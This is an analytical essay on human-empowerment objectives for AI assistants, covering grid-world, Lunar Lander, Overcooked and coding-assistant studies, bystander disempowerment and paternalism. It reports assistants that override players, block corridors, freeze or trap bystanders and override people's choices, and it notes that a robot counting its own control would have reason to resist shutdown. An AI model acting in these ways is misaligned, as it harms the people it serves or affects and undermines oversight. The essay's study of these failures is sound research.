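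Here $s$ is the present state, $A_H$ is what Ruth does once the robot has acted, and $S'$ is the state that follows. The inner maximum is Ruth's potential empowerment.

### One step with Ruth

Suppose Ruth is in the hall and the robot considers only her next move. She can stay there or go into the kitchen, so she has 1 bit of control over where she will be. The robot has time for one job before she moves.

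| The robot's job | Places Ruth could be after her move | Her control in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 2 | 1 |
| Unlock a second door to the kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Unlock the garden door | 3 | 1.58 |
| Move the box that blocks the bedroom and the study | 4 | 2 |
| Carry her into the garden, where she can't manage the step back up | 1 | 0 |

The robot moves the box, even if Ruth is on her way to the garden. At the next step it unlocks the garden door, which raises her control to 2.32 bits. She gets to the garden one step later than if the robot had known her plan, but the robot avoids the risk of wrongly guessing "bedroom" and leaving the garden door locked.

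To fill in the table, the robot has to know what Ruth can do. Du and colleagues describe a robot that operates four doors. One is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more control than opening one of that pair and the remaining door.

The calculation also covers only Ruth's control, so the robot would incur no penalty for putting the box in front of her lodger's door. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping a user can disempower a bystander.

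### Protecting and obeying

Isaac Asimov's three laws require his fictional robots to avoid harming people, obey them, and protect themselves, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, pursue similar aims with three quantities that a robot can calculate without understanding human language. A robot that maximises Ruth's control has reason to protect her, because an injury would reduce her control. Maximising its own control gives the robot reason to keep itself in working order, and maximising Ruth's control over the robot gives it reason to respond to her.

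If Ruth has eight commands and the robot reacts to each in a different way, she has 3 bits of control over it, and if it ignores her, she has none. But the measure requires only that the reactions differ. A robot that reliably brought slippers when she asked for tea, and tea when she asked for slippers, would still give her 3 bits. She could learn which command brings which item, but she would reasonably think the robot was broken.

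Salge and Polani illustrated the proposal with proof-of-principle scenarios. Designers who adopt it still have to decide what the robot should do when the three quantities conflict, for example when it can protect Ruth only by ignoring an order. Asimov's ranking of his laws settles that conflict, but under this proposal somebody has to choose how much weight each quantity gets.

### When is it better to guess the goal?

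Du and colleagues compared human empowerment with goal inference in a small grid world. A simulated person heads for a goal but can't move the heavy blocks around her. An assistant can move them, and it sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. In the goal-inference version, the assistant updates the probability of each goal on a list of candidates as the person moves. In the empowerment version, the assistant estimates her control by sampling 1,000 possible futures and counting the distinct results.

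The table gives the success rate over 100 trials, with the average number of steps in the successful ones.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the right one | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
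| Human empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Goal inference works better when the assistant's list of possible goals is short and correct. It fails when the assistant is wrong or unsure about the goal and puts a block on top of it. The simulated person then waits beside the block, which gives the assistant no new evidence, and both stay where they are until the trial ends after 1,000 steps. A real person would probably point at the block, so the test overstates how fragile goal inference is.

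In the middle of the grid, human empowerment took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with a correct list. Whether the slower method is worth using depends on how often the list is wrong and how long a failure lasts. If every failure lasts the full 1,000 steps, human empowerment is faster on average once the right goal is missing from the list in about one case in 200. If the assistant notices and fixes the problem so that a failure lasts only 20 steps, the right goal has to be missing in more than a quarter of cases for human empowerment to be faster. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid of the two methods. An assistant that switched from goal inference to human empowerment when the person got stuck would move the block off her goal.

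A longer list doesn't always help, because behaviour can be ambiguous. Suppose Ruth walks to the garden door, looks out and turns back. She may not want to go out, or she may want to but overestimate the danger of the ice. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation can't always identify both a person's biases and her goals. A robot that maximises Ruth's control grits the path in either case. But if she says "I'm going to the garden", the robot doesn't have to guess her goal, and it wastes her time if it moves the box first.

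### Help that gets in the way

The same assistants can also prevent people from reaching their goals. Du and colleagues tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's commands but couldn't see the flags. One version learned only from the game's rewards, while another also earned a small bonus for control. The version with the bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%.

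To calculate the bonus, the program simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied. The player and the copilot steered the same craft, so this measured how controllable the craft was, whoever was steering, and wasn't a clean measure of the player's influence. Players rated their control over the lander higher with the bonus (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of questions asked. Some commented that the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their control over the left and right thrusters.

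When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, because a hovering craft can still go in many directions and a landed one can't. The AI that kept Ruth in the town square all day had the same reason to prevent her from choosing, since any choice would have left her with fewer options.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, found a similar failure that depended on the horizon, the number of steps ahead over which choice is measured. They trained a helper to increase the choice of another agent, the leader, which wanted an apple. They measured choice either by counting the states the leader might reach within the horizon, given how it usually behaves, or by the entropy of those states. In a world without chance, this entropy equals effective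 empowerment.

In one test, a closed door separated the leader from its apple, and only the helper could work the switch. With a long enough horizon, the helper learned to stand on the switch and hold the door open. In the other test, the leader could reach the apple without help, but the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because an agent in a dead end has few moves available. This preserved the leader's choice of moves but kept it from the apple. With a long horizon and enough weight on later steps, the helper stayed out of the way.

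Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' method on both tests, with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. The helper opened the door only with horizons of 2 to 5 steps and left the corridor clear only with horizons of 1 or 2, so it passed both tests only with a horizon of 2. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's measure mixes the helper's control with the leader's.

Forecasting where the leader might go over a long horizon takes too much computation in larger worlds. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore looked only one step ahead in their bigger experiments, although a short horizon had led the helper to block the corridor. Looking one step ahead worked well in these experiments. In a game where two agents must gather apples together, the leader did about as well as with a helper trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from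 its pursuers better than helpers trained on its reward did. The pursuers rarely caught the leader in any one step, so the reward gave the helpers little to learn from, whereas the measure of choice changed all the time.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* raises the problem that maximising control could count against important decisions, such as having a child. A couple with a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. Measuring control over a longer horizon might not help, since a child limits some of its parents' options for many years.

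### Learning which actions matter

The method of Du and colleagues needs a simulator to try out possible futures, and there is no simulator of Ruth's house. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces it with two predictors that learn from experience. Each learns to pick out the state that really followed a given moment from a set that also contains states from other moments, a technique called contrastive learning. One predictor knows what the person did at that moment and the other doesn't. The difference between their scores estimates

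$$\log_2\frac{P(s_+\mid s,a_R,a_H)}{P(s_+\mid s,a_R)}$$

up to a constant, where $s_+$ is a later state. The assistant receives this difference as its reward. Its average is a measure of the person's effective empowerment.

Suppose Ruth turns towards the garden half the time, gets there in 80% of those cases, and never ends up there otherwise. If we don't know which way she turned, the chance that she ends up there is 40%. When she turns that way and arrives, the ratio of 80% to 40% is 2 and the robot's reward is 1 bit. If the robot carried her to the garden whatever she did, both probabilities would be 100% and it would get no reward. Under this formula, the robot therefore gets more reward for helping Ruth do things than for doing them for her.

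In the grid world with two blocks, this method did about as well as Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers also tried it in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant's partner was a program trained to imitate human players.

| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Reward inference | Method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
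|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant learned to follow its partner's lead. In one kitchen, it waited for the partner to put an onion into an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. The scores are weaker evidence against goal inference in general, because the version tested never clearly beat random movement.

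The paper also gives a guarantee. If $J$ is the average reward that the person obtains and $\mathcal{E}$ is her effective empowerment, added up over time with a discount, then for a long enough horizon

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\leq\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state can still be reached eventually. Ruth's life meets neither condition, since she cares about some things far more than others and a bad fall can't be undone. The guarantee is also an average over possible goals, so it offers no protection to a couple with the particular wish for a child.

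No real people took part in these experiments. The assistant also has to observe the person's actions, which is easy in a video game but much harder in a house.

### Finishing only the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) applies human empowerment to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. Such an assistant often proposes a long block of code that rests on one wrong assumption. The programmer accepts it and then has to find and fix the mistake. The researchers wanted an assistant that writes the routine parts and stops where the programmer has a decision to make.

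They use predictability to find these places. Suppose a programmer is writing code for Ruth's robot and has typed "for room in". The next word is almost certainly "rooms", so typing it does little to determine what the program will do. The next line could make the robot vacuum each room, check its windows or look for Ruth. The assistant should supply "rooms" and leave that line to the programmer.

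The method works as follows.

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely each continuation is, given the text before the cut. The continuations are the next token of the real program (a word or part of a word), the next two tokens, and so on.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose probability as a whole is above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation and then stop.

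If $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability, $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut and $\eta$ sets the threshold, the length to keep is

$$i^*=\max\{\,i : -\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\}$$

Say the next five tokens have probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95%, 90% and 30%. The first four together have a probability of 83%, and all five together have a probability of 25%. At $\eta = 0.32$ the threshold is 80%, so the assistant learns to stop after four tokens. At $\eta = 4$ the threshold is about 6%, so it learns to write the fifth token too and may continue. The main simulations used 0.32, but the study with people used 4 because participants in a pilot tended to prefer it. The assistant in that study was therefore trained to keep writing well past the point where the text was obvious.

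The programmer's effective empowerment is limited by how uncertain her typing is, because what she types can't carry more information about the future text than there was uncertainty about what she would type. If the next token is nearly certain, typing it gives her almost no effective empowerment, and she loses little by leaving it to the assistant. However, the training never measures how much control she has afterwards. It relies on the assumption that she will reach the choices that matter sooner if the assistant writes the predictable text.

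Predictability also doesn't measure how much a choice matters. If 95% of programmers would start a count at zero, the assistant has good reason to write "zero" even when the user needs to start at one. She can reject the suggestion only if she notices the problem, and such an error can ruin a program. A variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. Choosing the name still counts as control, as with the prisoner's light switches, because the method treats the text as the state of the world.

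### The simulated programmer and the 18 real ones

The researchers first tested their assistants with a language model acting as the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, this model accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The simulated programmer solved 17.6% of 554 competition problems with an empowerment-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, and 7.0% with the best rival assistant built on the same model.

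The abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained in the ordinary way. The researchers tested three assistants with two simulated programmers, and the gains over an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens range from 31% to 191% across the six pairings. The figure in the abstract therefore matches the best pairing rather than a typical one. The language model that played each programmer also wrote the programs used for training, so the assistants had learned what was predictable for that particular programmer. The comparison doesn't include a simulated programmer working alone.

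The human study had 18 participants. Each worked on one of two short Python problems, one of which was to simulate a walk across a grid with squares of lava. They spent 25 minutes without help, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and not knowing which was which. One was the empowerment-trained Llama model, and the other was the same model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

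| Result | Empowerment-trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% who preferred the empowerment-trained assistant were 14 of 18 people. The reported $p = 0.015$ fits a one-sided test, which checks only for a preference for that assistant. A two-sided test, which checks for a preference in either direction, would give about 0.03. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from just over half to more than 90%. 61% of participants judged the empowerment-trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, a difference that chance could easily produce.

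The empowerment-trained assistant's acceptance rate was 31% higher than the other assistant's, but participants still accepted fewer than one in ten of its suggestions. Because it made 38% fewer suggestions, each participant accepted about 17 from it and about 21 from the other. Accounting for length also changes the deletion comparison. If accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted about 22% of what they accepted from the empowerment-trained assistant and 16% of what they accepted from the other.

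This is reasonable evidence that programmers like short, infrequent suggestions. It is much weaker evidence for empowerment, because the two assistants differed in more than the stopping rule, as only one had extra training on programming problems. A fairer comparison would have been with an assistant given the same training but randomly chosen stopping points, like the one the researchers included in their simulations. They also didn't measure how much control the participants had, and the problems were small competition-style exercises with few real design decisions.

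### Does the assistant really do without goals?

None of these assistants needs a description of what a particular person wants, and only the rivals that infer goals keep a list of possible goals. In that narrow sense, human empowerment does avoid goal inference. But the designers still have to make choices that depend on what people are likely to want.

The horizon is the clearest example, because the right choice depends on the goal of whoever is being helped. Franzmeyer and colleagues know that a short horizon is wrong for the dead-end corridor because they know where the apple is. If the leader had wanted to stay in the open part of the grid, the blocked corridor would not have mattered. A designer who sets the horizon for Ruth's robot has to guess whether the things she cares about take minutes or years.

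Designers also choose which states count towards a person's control. A robot that measures Ruth's control over which room she is in would move the box, while one that measures her control over what she can eat would stock the fridge. With goal-based power, which scores the range of goals a person could attain, designers instead choose which possible goals to include.

The model of the person also introduces goals, though less visibly. Potential empowerment counts everything Ruth could do, including things she would never want to do. The later methods use effective empowerment, which depends on what she actually does. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents this as an advantage, because the assistant helps people reach "the desired states, not all states". That works only because her behaviour already reflects her goals, but it also reflects her circumstances. If Ruth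 has stopped trying the garden door because the path is always icy, a robot guided by her habits has little reason to grit the path.

The coding assistant comes closest to ordinary goal inference. Its stopping rule relies on a model's prediction of what the programmer will write next, and a good prediction has to reflect what she is trying to do. The researchers withheld the problem statement from this model, but in their standard instructions to the assistant, printed in an appendix to *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, they ask it to "try to infer what the human wants".

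## Whom can an AI harm by maximising people's control?

Suppose a heavy box keeps Ruth out of her bedroom and her study, and the only free floor is outside the room of her lodger, Sam. If the robot moves the box there, Ruth's control rises from 1 bit to 2. Sam, who could reach four places before, can no longer leave his room, so his control falls from 2 bits to 0. A robot that maximises only Ruth's control would move the box.

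Sam is a bystander, a person affected by an assistant that serves someone else. The robot can harm Ruth too, because she sometimes wants less control than it could give her.

### Comparing one assistant with another

Sam might have little control simply because the house is cramped, which isn't the robot's fault. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* therefore compares a bystander's control under the trained assistant with the control he would have under a reference assistant in the same surroundings:

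$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)$$

$J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over time with a discount. The trained assistant follows the policy $\pi$ and the reference assistant follows $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander. For example, if Sam would have 20 bits of empowerment over a morning with the reference assistant but has 14 with Ruth's robot, the robot has reduced his empowerment by 6 bits.

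This measure detects losses that a list of reachable places would not show. If the robot wheeled Sam from room to room on a timetable, he would still visit every room, but his actions would not determine where he went next.

The researchers also prove that a bystander loses control if the assistant makes harmful trade-offs often enough. Suppose it makes ten more moves than the reference assistant does that help Ruth but reduce Sam's control by at least 0.3 bits each. If he gains at most 2 bits from everything else it does, he ends up at least 1 bit worse off. The proof does little more than add up gains and losses, but it shows that the harm depends on what the assistant has learned to do as well as on the layout of the house.

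### Four hundred small grids

The experiments used simulated grids of 5 × 5 cells with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal by the shortest route, earn a point for reaching it, and then get a new goal somewhere else. The assistant serves only the user. One version learned to maximise the user's control over the next three steps, and the other used goal inference. (An appendix lists the user's goal among the things the goal-inference version could observe, so it may have had little to infer.)

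The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and tried both versions. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander. The standard errors are about five percentage points, except for the highest figure, where the standard error is about two.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's control | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
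| Push boxes next to its body | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to its body | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

For assistants with a body, chance could easily explain the difference between the two objectives. For those without one, it couldn't.

The paper counts any loss of control, however small, so an assistant that was as likely to raise a bystander's control as to lower it would score about 50%. Five of the eight rates lie between 43% and 61%, and only the 96% rate points to nearly constant harm. When the control-maximising assistant had no body, the bystander kept or gained control in about 70% of layouts.

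In one of the worst layouts, an assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and couldn't pull them back. It then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, an assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stayed in it until the user came that way. In a third, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but it learned to leave it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

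Whether the trained assistant harmed the bystander in that last case depends heavily on which reference assistant it is compared with. The one used acted at random, so it would sometimes have freed her by accident. A reference assistant that did nothing would have left her in the corner, and by that comparison the trained assistant left her no worse off. Neither baseline is obviously the right one. People blame someone who could free a trapped person with no effort and walks past, but they don't usually say that he took away her freedom.

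The grids are also tiny, and the researchers generated them so that the user could start boxed in and need the assistant's help. The simulated bystander never adapts, whereas a real one would complain. The rates therefore show that an assistant can disempower bystanders in many arrangements, but they don't indicate how often this would happen in a home or an office.

### Why freezing separated the two objectives

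When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the rate under goal inference rose from 58% to 96%. Under control maximisation it fell from 31% to 27%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that the reason is how each assistant models people. A bystander pursuing her own goal sometimes gets in the user's way, and an assistant that pursues only the user's goal can prevent this by freezing her. It did so whenever she tried to move while the user was nearby.

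A program calculates the control-maximising assistant's reward. It simulates each move the user could make, followed by two steps in which the user moves at random, and measures how well the first move predicts where the user ends up. Everyone else moves at random throughout the simulation, including the bystander, whatever she is really going to do. Her actual plans therefore don't count as an obstacle, and the assistant has less reason to stop her.

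If that is right, the bystander was safer because the assistant's model of her was crude. An assistant that could predict that Sam was about to block the doorway Ruth needed might well have reason to freeze him. The explanation also has a gap. Random movement is noise, which normally lowers control, so the assistant should still gain from freezing the bystander if its calculation accounts for her then staying still. The researchers offer their explanation as a hypothesis and report no test with a different model of the bystander. The 27% is therefore weak evidence that an AI that maximises one person's control would not harm other people.

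### Counting the bystander too

An obvious fix is to have the robot maximise the sum of both people's control. Putting the box outside Sam's door would then lower the total from 3 bits to 2, so the robot would look for somewhere else to put it.

The researchers tried this joint objective on another 110 layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's control disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, far more often than in the first experiment. The joint objective raised the bystander's control in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than when the assistant maximised only her control.

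An assistant that stops taking things from Sam will often have less to give Ruth, so the user's loss isn't necessarily a flaw. But maximising the sum of their control protects Sam only when he loses more than Ruth gains. If he would lose 1 bit and she would gain 1.5, the robot still moves the box. Giving his control twice the weight of hers would prevent this, but the mathematics doesn't determine the right weight, and Ruth may not want to buy a robot that puts her lodger first. The robot would also need to know what every bystander can do, which would be hard in a busy street.

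### When people want less control

The robot can harm Ruth even when nobody else is in the house. She controls almost nothing while she is asleep, so a robot that plans only an hour ahead has reason to keep her awake. One that plans a week ahead lets her sleep only because exhaustion would reduce her control more than sleep does. If a pill could replace sleep without harming her health, the robot would have reason to push her to take it, even if she loved sleeping.

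A binding promise is a harder case. Suppose Ruth promises to spend every Sunday with her sister, who is ill. If she means it, she can no longer use her Sundays for anything else, and her sister values the promise because Ruth can't easily get out of it. Some promises increase Ruth's control, such as a promise to repay that gets her a loan, but this one doesn't, so a robot that maximises her control has reason to talk her out of making it or to keep an excuse ready.

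Death ends all of a person's control, so the robot would always oppose it, even for a dying patient who refuses another operation. Cannell expects a fully aligned AI to prevent suicide as well. He argues that suicidal thoughts come from suffering, and that most people would choose to live if the suffering could be removed. This is a strong argument for helping someone through a crisis, but it is much weaker for the dying patient, whose suffering may be impossible to relieve and whose decision may fit her lifelong values.

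Cannell concedes part of the objection. He says that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want, hence the "almost" in his essay's title. He also argues that many apparent sacrifices are really exchanges, as when people spend money on dinner with friends and strengthen their friendships. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is a real exception, but thinks an AI could learn such short-term wishes much more easily than long-term ones.

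The concession is too small, because Ruth's promise isn't a short-term pleasure. It may be her most lasting commitment, and it leaves her with fewer options for years. An AI that learned her tastes to handle her meals, but maximised her control in everything else, would still oppose the promise. People's long-term wants include things that use up their control as well as things that increase it.

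### Is the freedom to give up control a kind of control?

A defender can reply that an AI which maximises Ruth's control would preserve her ability to make promises. Being able to bind herself adds to what she can do, so losing that ability would reduce her control.

The reply is correct about the moment of choice, but it fails once the AI also counts the days that follow. Suppose Ruth has four ways to spend each of the next ten days, which gives her 2 bits of control a day. Today the robot can offer her a fifth option, to commit the other nine days irrevocably to her sister. The offer raises her control today from 2 bits to 2.32. If she accepts, she has 0 bits instead of 2 on each of the other nine days, a loss of 18. The robot will therefore make the offer only if she is almost certain to refuse it, with a chance of accepting below about 1.8%.

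Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, expect the same pattern for means of self-harm. Their AI would weigh the power a person gains from having such means against the power she might lose later. It would provide them only if it believed she was sufficiently rational and would most probably not harm herself. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* repeats the prediction, as a hypothesis without formal analysis, and adds that the AI would be even less willing to provide the means to harm others. People may want exactly this caution with a dangerous drug, but the calculation treats a promise the same way, because it counts only the options that are lost.

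The reply does work when people can take their control back. Ruth, for example, might let her sister handle her bills but be free to end the arrangement at any time. Sleep is similar if somebody can wake her. The conflict is over choices that are valuable because they are final, or that are unavoidably final.

Designers could have the robot count only the control Ruth has when she chooses, and ignore any control she has or loses later. The robot would then offer her the promise, but also the drug.

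### Protecting later choices from present ones

An AI that maximises a person's long-run control has a standing reason to override her choices for her own good, which is paternalism. A robot with this objective would normally grit an icy path so that Ruth could go for her walk. Suppose it has run out of grit, and a walk now carries a 1% risk of a fall that would reduce her control by 1 bit a day for 200 days. The expected loss is 2 bits. Locking the garden door for the day leaves her one place to be instead of two, a loss of only 1 bit. So the robot locks the door, as it would if its designers had scored it on hours without a fall.

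Most people would accept some interference here. If Ruth hasn't noticed the ice, the robot should tell her, and catch her arm if there is no time to talk. If she knows about the ice and wants her walk anyway, locking her in is harder to justify. The calculation gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't include whether she understands the risk.

A milder form of interference is to ask her whether she is sure. *A Fair Objective* analyses this for a person who wants one of two things done and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The AI acts only after she has given the same answer a set number of times in a row, and starts again if her answers differ. With a discount factor of 0.99 for the person, the best policy is to ask for confirmation once. That reduces the chance of carrying out the wrong order from 10% to about 1.2%, but causes a short delay. The AI always obeys in the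 end, because otherwise she couldn't reach her goal.

That result holds if the AI values only the person's present power. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI which also values her later power asks more often, because each delay before an irreversible act keeps the choice open to her for longer. A few questions help to prevent mistakes, but a robot that asked Ruth twenty times whether she really meant to give away her savings would wear her down.

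Addiction is the strongest case for overriding someone, since it seems to damage the capacity to choose. But measures of control don't detect it well. Suppose Ruth gambles on her phone every evening and can't stop. Putting the phone down still counts as something she could do, so her potential empowerment falls only as her money runs out. Her effective empowerment is low because her evenings are all alike, but it would be just as low if she played the piano every evening.

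One possible solution is to let people set their own limits. On a calm morning, Ruth asks the robot to block the gambling app after six o'clock, and at eight that evening she orders it to lift the block. The robot has to override one of her requests, and there is a good case for following the morning one if she still stands by it when she is calm. A robot that maximises her control would also keep the block, but because it protects her savings. It would have blocked the app without being asked, and it would also have resisted if she had calmly decided that morning to give those savings to her sister.

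Sharma and colleagues, who studied disempowerment in conversations with Claude, argue instead that deferring to someone disempowers a person only if it distorts her beliefs, value judgements or actions. Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which another person has authority over them, without necessarily being disempowered. On this view, Ruth can hand over her bills permanently and lose nothing important. But an AI that replaces her judgement with its own risks disempowering her, even if it is trying to help.

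Their data also show why it would be unwise to accept every surrender of control. Some users addressed the assistant as "Master" or "owner", asked its permission for basic decisions, and told it that it knew better than they did. This sometimes continued for more than 100 exchanges and covered money and physical safety. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Some of these users may have wanted such a relationship, while others may not have been capable of choosing one. An assistant that sees only the transcript often can't tell which, and counting the person's remaining options won't help, because the number may be the same in both cases.

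### Who counts?

The joint objective in the bystander study covered two people. Extending it to everyone requires deciding whom to include, and the formula for control can't determine this because it applies to a cat or a thermostat as well as to Ruth. *A Fair Objective* and the earlier paper by Heitzig and Potham both leave open who counts as human, and both predict that the question will arise when an AI acts on a large scale.

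If animals don't count, the robot has reason to block a hedgehog's only route through the garden to make Ruth's path slightly wider. If they do, it has to decide whether to let the cat out, which would give the cat more control but might let it kill a wren, leaving the wren with none. Measuring control in bits is a poor guide to how much each person or animal should matter, because an animal that can run, climb and swim may have more control over where it will be in a minute than Ruth, who walks with a stick.

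Counting AI systems would change the objective more radically. A program that can send any of 1,024 messages at each step has 10 bits of control, and its owner can copy it a million times. An AI that added up control across people and programs would soon have reason to spend its resources on running programs. If Ruth's robot counted itself, part of its objective would be its own empowerment, which would give it reasons to resist being switched off. Leaving out all AI systems avoids these problems, but it would be a mistake if some of them have interests of their own.

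Future people raise the question of how many people there should be, as well as how much each should count. An AI that maximises total control should prefer 30 people with 1 bit of control each to 10 people with 2 bits each, since the totals are 30 and 20. Maximising the average avoids that result but creates a worse one, because the average rises when the people with the least control no longer exist. The measure in *A Fair Objective* can also favour fewer people. At a moderate setting, it gives one person with 1 bit a score of 1, and two people with 1 bit each a score of 0. This does no harm in the paper's comparisons, which keep the set of people fixed, but the paper leaves questions about population size open.

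The discount factor also determines how much future people's control counts, which is a moral question, without anyone having to argue for the answer. At 0.99 a year, the control of someone living 500 years from now counts less than 1% as much as Ruth's does today.

### Adding up control

Even with an agreed list of people, an AI that maximises the sum of their control may have reason to concentrate it in a few of them. Whether it does depends on how a person's control grows with their resources.

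In some cases, people's total control is highest when they have equal numbers of options. Suppose the robot can give each of ten options to either Ruth or Sam. If Sam gets nine and Ruth one, their control adds up to 3.17 bits. If each gets five, it adds up to 4.64 bits. Control is measured as the logarithm of the number of options, so an extra option adds more control for someone who has few.

Heitzig and Potham think it plausible, however, that control in bits rises in proportion to money, because a rich person can pay others to make independent choices in her favour. If each helper makes one yes-or-no choice, ten helpers give 10 bits of control in total whether Ruth and Sam employ five each or Sam employs all ten, so the sum gives no reason to prefer the equal split. If helpers are more useful together and control rises with the square of their number, an equal split gives 25 + 25 = 50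 bits, while giving all ten to Sam gives 100.

Differences between people have the same effect. A bicycle would give Sam many new places to go but Ruth none, and the same is true of most things that require strength, speed or good eyesight. An AI that maximises the sum keeps giving to whoever gains the most bits, which will often be the person who already has the most. It would even take away Ruth's last choice between two things, which is worth 1 bit, if this let Sam go from 32 options to more than 64.

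Heitzig and Potham don't want an AI to concentrate power in this way, so they replace the plain sum with one that gives most weight to the people who have least. Even their AI would prefer an unequal split if control rose steeply enough with resources.

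## Can a better measure of human power repair the objective?

Empowerment counts the outcomes Ruth can bring about, whether or not anyone could want them. Heitzig and Potham proposed in August 2025 to count possible goals instead, and revised the proposal a year later in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their measure, goal-based power, is roughly the logarithm of the number of goals a person could attain if she had them. The robot needs a list of possible goals and a model of how she would act on each, including her mistakes, but it doesn't estimate which goal she has.

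The model of Ruth's behaviour removes some faults of the older measure. The robot that swaps her tea and slippers gives her as many bits of empowerment as an obedient one, but less goal-based power, because the model predicts that she will ask for tea when she wants tea and so won't get it. The money in a safe adds almost nothing to her power if she doesn't know the code, because the model predicts that she can only guess it.

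### One person's power

A goal is a set of states in which it counts as attained, such as all the states with Ruth in the garden. Her capability $C_g(s)$ to attain goal $g$ from state $s$ is 1 if she has already attained it, and 0 if the world has reached an end without it. Otherwise it is

$$C_g(s)=\gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor below 1. In words, $C$ is the probability that she attains the goal, reduced for delay. At $\gamma_h=0.99$, a goal she is certain to attain in ten steps has a capability of 0.90. The average covers what Ruth would do if she had this goal, what the robot does, and what other people do, averaged over their possible goals.

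Her individual power adds up these capabilities over all her possible goals:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

A person who can choose among eight goals and be sure of attaining whichever she picks has 3 bits of power. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so an unreliable goal counts for less than its probability of being attained. *A Fair Objective* recommends $\zeta=2$. Ignoring delay, Ruth's remote control, whose two buttons each work 90% of the time, then gives her $\log_2(2\times 0.81)=0.70$ bits over where the blinds will be tonight. If the buttons worked half the time, she would have −1 bit. Part of the argument for $\zeta=2$ is that it puts a person whose outcomes are decided by chance as far below zero as a person who fully controls the same outcomes is above it.

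The formula follows from a list of axioms, of which these do most of the work:

- Only the capabilities count, and not which goals they belong to.
- Adding a goal that she has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
- Shifting capability from a harder goal to an easier one increases her power.
- Delaying everything equally doesn't change which of two situations gives her more power.
- If two parts of her life don't affect each other, her power in the two adds up.

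Together with some technical conditions, the first two axioms lead to a sum with one term per goal. The third makes each term grow faster than capability, the fourth makes each term a power $C^\zeta$, and the last introduces the logarithm. The axioms for capability $C$ are weaker and allow several formulas, so Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

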